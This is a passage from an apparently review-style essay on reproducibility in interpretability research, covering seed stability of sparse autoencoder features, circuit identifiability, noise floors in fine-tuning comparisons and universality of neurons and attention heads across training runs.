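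Using ranks in Chanin's problem shows how much the result depends on assuming normality. Suppose a researcher has five scores for one SAE and a single score for another. If the SAEs are equally good, the single score will be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take 39 evaluations of the first SAE. Most researchers would accept a gap of ten standard deviations with far fewer evaluations, and they would usually be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about rare outcomes that five scores can't test.

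The assumption is sometimes wrong. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, the overlaps between GPT-2 circuits fell into separate clusters. Suppose a fitting method lands in one of two clusters with equal probability. Four runs will all land in the same cluster one time in eight. Their standard deviation would then be small, and a later run from the other cluster would look like a large effect.

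A normal distribution is a reasonable guess for benchmark scores that average over many examples or datasets, so the t-based threshold is the practical choice for them. The threshold makes less sense for distances between graphs or dictionaries, because each run is used in several distances. A researcher who can do eight runs can avoid much of the problem by running each of two methods four times and checking whether the results overlap.

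### A pattern that was there before fine-tuning

Some claims about fine-tuning are based on a single model. In Chen and colleagues' graph for the model trained with reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total edge weight. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the edges of the original model's graph, the figure averaged 33.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The concentration is far above chance, but that alone does not show that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's computation in a few hubs.

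But the original model already had 42.7%. In what Chen and colleagues call a matched-base control, they compute the same statistic on the original model, with the same SAE and text, and attribute only the change to fine-tuning, here 0.2 points. Shuffling the weights couldn't have revealed the mistake, because it tests whether the concentration is greater than chance, not whether fine-tuning caused it.

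SFT stood out about as clearly when the comparison used random directions instead of the trained SAE. Detecting the change therefore doesn't depend on the trained SAE, though the SAE is useful for naming the features involved.

### A conclusion withdrawn because of the GPUs

At first, the effect of DPO seemed to grow with the length of training, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it did. None of the four runs was outside the band after 12 steps, two were after 29, and all four were after 60.

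However, the graph of the original model came from one type of GPU and the DPO graphs came from others. As mentioned earlier, changing the GPU type alone moves the graph by 0.030–0.037. When the team rebuilt all the graphs on the same type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the conclusion. The SFT result still held because it was much larger than this error.

The researchers suspect that small rounding differences reorder the edges near the cutoff of 10,000. This could also explain why the bands for LoRA and reinforcement learning are all about as wide as the GPU effect. If a couple of hundred edges are close to the cutoff, almost any small disturbance will reorder them. In that case, much of the noise floor comes from how the graph is built rather than from differences in what the runs learned. Comparing the edge weights without a cutoff would test this.

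### Different edges but no clear change in mechanism

Even a change well above the noise floor doesn't show that the model computes its answers differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that circuits with different edges can do the same job, so Chen and colleagues planned a causal test and set its rules before running it.

They selected one group of layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph and another whose edges appeared only in the original graph. On 4,816 new passages, they replaced each group's activations with those from another passage and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Disrupting the SFT-only features changed the fine-tuned model's predictions 12 times as much as disrupting random features that activate equally often. By the median, the ratio was only 3.5, so a few passages account for much of the effect.

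These features therefore matter, but they could have mattered just as much before fine-tuning, so the decisive comparison is how their importance changed relative to the features found only in the original graph. Their relative importance fell slightly with both 10,000 and 5,000 edges. With 2,000 edges, the test failed its own check because disrupting the original-only features had less effect than disrupting random ones.

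The result was "mixed" under the rules set in advance, and Chen and colleagues stopped describing the change as rewiring. The experiment supports the claim that SFT reproducibly changes which features are active together, but not the claim that it changes the mechanism.

### What to report

The two studies suggest a short list of things a paper should state when it claims a difference. In this list, reruns with new seeds count as the control condition of an experiment, not an extra experiment, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe them.

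1. What varied between runs, and what stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues' DPO runs all saw the data in the same order, while the SFT runs didn't, so the DPO band left out one source of noise. When they reshuffled the data for each DPO run, the standard deviation of the band rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and the number of runs outside it after 29 steps fell from one to zero. The type of GPU belongs here too.

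2. The number of independent runs. Snapshots of one run don't count as runs, and neither do pairs. With a rank-based test, this number alone determines the best possible p-value.

3. Every pairwise score, with enough decimal places. A mean can hide clusters, and readers need the individual scores to apply a different test. Chen and colleagues once reported a difference of 30.7 standard deviations on a second measure of similarity, then found that the reruns differed only in the last recorded digit. They withdrew the figure and now calculate such ratios only when the spread is larger than the rounding step.

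4. The chance level for the same score. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports one beside every stability score. A fixed bar, such as the overlap of 0.8 suggested for circuits, is no substitute.

5. The smallest effect that the experiment could have detected. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on function-calling prompts, where the graphs varied much more from run to run. Only a change of about 0.08 in overlap would have stood out there, roughly three times the effect of SFT on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning showed no effect on these prompts, but neither did SFT, so the experiment says nothing about either. Including a change that is known to be detectable, as they did with SFT, is a good way to find this out.

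6. "Not detected" instead of "absent" when a difference is within the noise. To claim that an effect is absent, a researcher has to decide in advance how small an effect would be negligible and then show that the true effect is smaller than that. Chen and colleagues didn't do this for reinforcement learning, so they report only that they detected no change.

For reinforcement learning on ordinary text, five runs that differed in seed, length and, in one case, reward were 0.035–0.039 apart and 0.034–0.039 from the original model. To stand out by two standard deviations, a run's distance from the original had to exceed the average distance between runs by about 0.0023, a tenth of the excess for SFT. No run was that far away, and at least one was unusually close to the original. The result doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or one that all five runs share.

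## What a failure to replicate says about the model

A feature or circuit that doesn't reappear in a rerun may have been an accident of the first fitting, or it may be a real part of the model that the rerun missed. A researcher needs to know why it didn't reappear before deciding what to do about it.

### Four reasons a finding doesn't come back

A result may fail to replicate because the researcher used too little data or training. A circuit search on 50 prompts can miss an edge that it would find every time on 5,000, and SAE training can stop before the rare features have settled. If this is the reason, agreement should keep rising as the researcher adds data or training steps. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues saw the share of unstable features level off at about 8%, so longer training is unlikely to stabilize most of the remaining ones.

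The fitting method may also get stuck in a local optimum, so that most runs end with a dictionary that fits the activations slightly worse than the best one. The runs should then have different final losses, and those with the lowest losses should agree with each other better than the rest do. A direct test is to copy the missing feature into another run's dictionary and continue training. If the feature remains and the loss ends up lower than further training alone would make it, the other run had failed to find the feature.

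Paulo and Belrose considered a more specific fault called feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" doesn't activate on the word "lion" because a feature for that word already covers it. With longer training, absorption gets worse but agreement between seeds improves, so they doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement.

A third reason is that several descriptions fit equally well, as with the rotated features in the four-feature example. The signs of this are equal losses, low matched cosines and a subspace overlap well above chance. The strongest test is to remove the whole group of features in each run and compare the effects. These should match across runs, even though the effects of removing single features don't.

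Finally, the finding may be spurious. If the feature fits a coincidence in the training sample, a second run should cover the same directions no better than chance, and removing the feature should have little effect on new text. If the feature comes from the method rather than from anything the model learned, the method should give equally convincing results on a network with random weights.

Different parts of one dictionary can be unstable for different reasons. In simulations by Song and colleagues, SAEs favoured common concepts, giving one group of concepts about 2.6 times as many features as a group half as common. Runs then disagree on common concepts because there are equally good features to choose from, and on rare concepts because there are too few features.

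### How much eight missing reruns prove

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one SAE, trains eight more with new seeds, and finds no match in any of them. If such a feature normally reappears with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of eight misses is $(1-p)^8$.

The table gives the probability of each number of matches for three kinds of feature. For a real, isolated feature, we use $p = 0.75$, the average in the GPT-2 experiment. For a feature in a shared subspace, we use $p = 0.25$, as in the synthetic data where 20 features lay in a plane. For a spurious feature, we assume $p = 0.02$.

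| Reruns with a match, out of 8 | Isolated feature | Shared subspace | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

Eight misses are about 6,600 times as likely for a feature in a shared subspace as for an isolated one, which practically rules out an isolated feature with this reappearance rate. They are only 8.5 times as likely for a spurious feature as for one in a shared subspace. That is evidence that the feature is spurious, but other knowledge can outweigh it. If the two kinds are equally common beforehand, the probability that the feature is spurious is about 89%. If subspace features are ten times as common as spurious ones, a shared subspace is still slightly more likely, at 54%.

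A few matches can be more informative than none. Two matches in eight reruns are about 31 times as likely for a shared-subspace feature as for a spurious one, and 81 times as likely as for an isolated one. More reruns also help. Eight misses in a row are 8.5 times as likely for a spurious feature as for a shared-subspace one, and 20 in a row are about 210 times as likely.

This calculation is weak because it assumes a single value of $p$ for each kind of feature. If half of all isolated features came back 99% of the time and half came back 51% of the time, the average would still be 0.75, but eight misses would be about a hundred times as likely as the table shows. Also, a real feature that only 2% of runs learn gives exactly the same numbers as a spurious one. No number of reruns can distinguish the two, because reruns only estimate $p$. That requires one of the other tests, such as removing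 the feature on new text.

### Two dictionaries that would both replicate

The calculation treats the feature as something that either exists or doesn't, which may be a mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) argues that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units. A canonical set is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

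"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's features are complete by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, using SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2, from 768 to 98,304 features. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was then counted twice. The paper also tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

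The paper's example of coloured shapes shows why this happens. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine combined features, although colour and shape are the simpler units.

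This evidence concerns dictionary size, not seeds, but it limits what seed agreement can prove. If every run of the small SAE found the same six features and every run of the large one found the same nine, both dictionaries would replicate perfectly, and a researcher would still have to choose between them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

I their argument about atomic units there is a gap, though.

 

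Directions for related concepts share components, so a second SAE could split "Einstein" into parts whether or not the model uses those parts separately.

### Curved concepts

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that we should expect instability if concepts aren't single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie on a loop, and those for temperatures and years lie along curves. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the team moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

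Such a concept has no preferred features. Suppose, for example, that its activations are spread evenly around a circle. Four features pointing north, east, south and west reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once. Four features rotated by 45 degrees do equally well. Each feature's best match in the other set has a cosine of 0.71, so the pair would barely pass the usual threshold of 0.7 and count as the same feature, even though the two peak at different values of the concept. On a sphere, which needs six features, some best matches can fall to 0.58, below the threshold.

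Real SAEs divide these shapes up even more. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found that the SAEs spread each shape over many partly redundant features. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that activate on years with a particular last digit and others that activate on a particular decade. The team concludes that researchers should interpret such features in groups.

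Features that cover neighbouring parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions, so decoder cosines can miss the groups they form. In a small test on colours, days and temperatures, cosines failed to recover the groups, but statistics on which features tend to activate together, or tend not to, worked much better. A group found this way could recur in a rerun even if none of its individual features do.

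The account is plausible but doesn't yet explain the measured instability. The Llama experiments varied the type, width and sparsity of the SAE, not the seed, so they don't show that SAEs trained from two different seeds divide the same curve differently.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Circuits in small networks can be searched for exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which came before their bootstrap study, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own standards pick out a single explanation. They apply the statistical concept of identifiability to explanations. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely.

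They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A good explanation should identify which of these the network uses, and where.

The team ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labellings on average, 45,543 in total. Starting from the algorithm didn't produce a unique explanation either. They took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where changing the activations had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

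As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since some circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing on these inputs. The test for a circuit is also lenient, because it doesn't account for what the rest of the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal reason for leaving a component out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough.

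They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a model, several explanations could be acceptable.

Reruns might not reveal any of this. A search that checked the subnetworks in a fixed order and stopped at the first perfect one would return the same circuit every time, even though 84 others would fit just as well.

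### Useful or reproducible

Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A single SAE evidently doesn't supply a complete list, since SAEs trained with other seeds learn interpretable features that it lacks. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of many ways to divide them into categories.

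Song and colleagues think this is giving up too early. Their most practical argument is that labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, and someone has to do it again if a new run produces different features. They also point out that outsiders can't inspect private training data, so when a company publishes a dictionary trained on such data, agreement across runs is one of the few reasons to trust its features. Finally, they argue that a claim about safety or causation needs a measured level of stability, because without a number no one can judge whether the features are stable enough.

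The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. A researcher who steers a model with a feature can test directly whether the steering works, so it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found the same feature. A claim that the model has no feature for deception is different, because the next run's dictionary might contain one. Disagreement between seeds is a serious problem for that kind of claim, and a pragmatic attitude doesn't help.

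Song and colleagues' weakest argument is that circuits built from shifting features are inherently suspect. The steering vectors built from unstable circuits, for instance, still changed little between draws of the examples.

### Agreement that comes from the method

Reruns can agree because they share something other than the model, such as a bias in the method or, in the case of the archetypal SAEs, the cluster centres they all started from.

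*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits found by EAP-IG with circuits found by RelP, another method of scoring components. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 when the parts were whole components and 0.16 when they were neurons, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

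Someone who reran only EAP-IG might see stable circuits and mistake them for the task's mechanism, when much of the agreement would have appeared for any task. RelP should also find any components that matter for nearly everything the model does, so its low agreement with EAP-IG suggests that the two methods are biased toward different components. Repeating an analysis with a second method is a harder test than repeating it with a second seed, and probably a more useful one.

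### Conclusions that recur when their parts don't

A conclusion can also hold when the circuits don't match. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for rare and common words that had different edges but performed the same function. They also swapped internal activations between the conditions and found them interchangeable, so the conclusion that one mechanism handles both kinds of word still held.

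A result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. To check, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the team's usual tests then detected the difference. For the word-frequency experiment, they calculated that they would probably have detected an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but could have missed smaller differences.

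How a circuit is tested also matters. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Almost any two circuits could look equivalent under such a lenient test.

Larger parts of a model also tend to recur across runs more than smaller ones. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran a circuit search with five seeds on ESM-3, a language model for proteins. Of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 83% appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 36% of the neurons. In a second protein model, the figures were 82% and 18%. Part of the gap is probably chance, because a model has far fewer heads than neurons and a circuit can include a larger share of them. Still, a claim about which heads do a job can replicate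 even when a claim about which neurons do it doesn't.

### A stable effect from unstable features?

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) reports what looks like the clearest case of a stable conclusion with unstable parts. It studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations such as the heat equation. Patil et al. trained three networks for each of six equations and fitted three SAEs to each network.

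The mean matched cosine between SAEs on the same network was 0.353, not far above the roughly 0.26 expected from unrelated dictionaries with 512 features in 128 dimensions. Only 1.5% of features had a match above 0.7.

Next they chose the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, and removed its contribution from the network. On average, 80% of the effect fell within 32% of the region of space and time they studied, compared with 59% of the region for principal components. They report that this localisation varied little between retrained networks, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations. They conclude that the localisation is a property of the network and doesn't depend on which SAE one fits.

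The experiment doesn't quite support that, because Patil and colleagues did the removals with only one of the three SAEs for each network, so they never tested whether localisation survives refitting the SAE to the same network. They also report standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33 in their main results, although these probably include differences between physical quantities.

There is a more basic problem with the measure. The network's output is a linear function of the layer they edited, so removing feature $k$ changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

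$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $d_k$ its direction. The term in brackets is the same everywhere, so the effect is large exactly where the feature is strongly active. Localisation therefore measures how sparse the feature's activations are, and SAE training enforces sparsity in every run. A sparse dictionary with a simpler, linear encoder scored almost the same (34%). By the formula in the paper, randomly chosen features with similar activity had even more localised effects for four of the six equations, although the text presents those results as an advantage for the chosen features.

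Another result from the same paper is better evidence. Every retrained network had a feature that tracked a physical quantity about equally well. For one equation, the best correlation was 0.943, with a standard deviation of only 0.008 across networks. This finding recurs even if the particular features don't, though it also needs to be repeated with the other SAEs.

### One model or all models of its kind

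Object reruns test claims about one trained model. That is enough for a company monitoring its deployed model, until it trains another. Testing a claim that language models in general contain some mechanism requires retrained models. *Universality* is the usual name for the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that whether it holds determines what kind of circuit research makes sense. If circuits recur, careful work on one model carries over to others; otherwise, researchers have to start again with each model.

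Neurons and attention heads are convenient for testing this because they are parts of the model, so nobody has to fit them. Any disagreement comes from the model's training or from the method of matching the parts.

Individual neurons mostly don't recur across training runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens of text in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs, but these "universal" neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, more than 80% of them remained universal at the next checkpoint, and removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

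The models could have learned the same concepts despite the low percentage, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and each model might combine the concepts differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this possibility and cites studies that compared SAE features instead and found much more similarity between models. It describes the evidence on circuits as mixed.

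Attention heads fall in between. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures, using 50 seeds for each one with up to eight layers and five for each one with twelve. An attention head produces a table of how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. The researchers compared these tables by cosine similarity and matched every head to the most similar one in the same layer of another model. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models.

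Chance similarity between heads could account for some of the dip in stability in the middle layers. The same study found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head that resembles the rest of its layer will have a good match in any model, even if the match does a different job. Comparing each best match with the typical similarity between heads in that layer would show how much of the dip is real. The finding that stability falls with longer prompts has a similar weakness. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree on it, and this forced agreement counts for more in a short prompt.

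Bali and colleagues also found that adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. So two training recipes can produce models that perform about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are. The residual stream was also more stable than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that models reach similar results in different ways, but the researchers measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosines, which aren't on the same scale.

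Large-scale structure seems to recur most reliably across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how groups of tokens become organised inside a small language model as it trains, and repeated part of the analysis on three more seeds. The overall shape of the map was very similar in all four models, but a cluster of tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of them. The cause of this difference is unknown. The paper adds that a method that made every seed look the same would be of little use for finding real differences between models.
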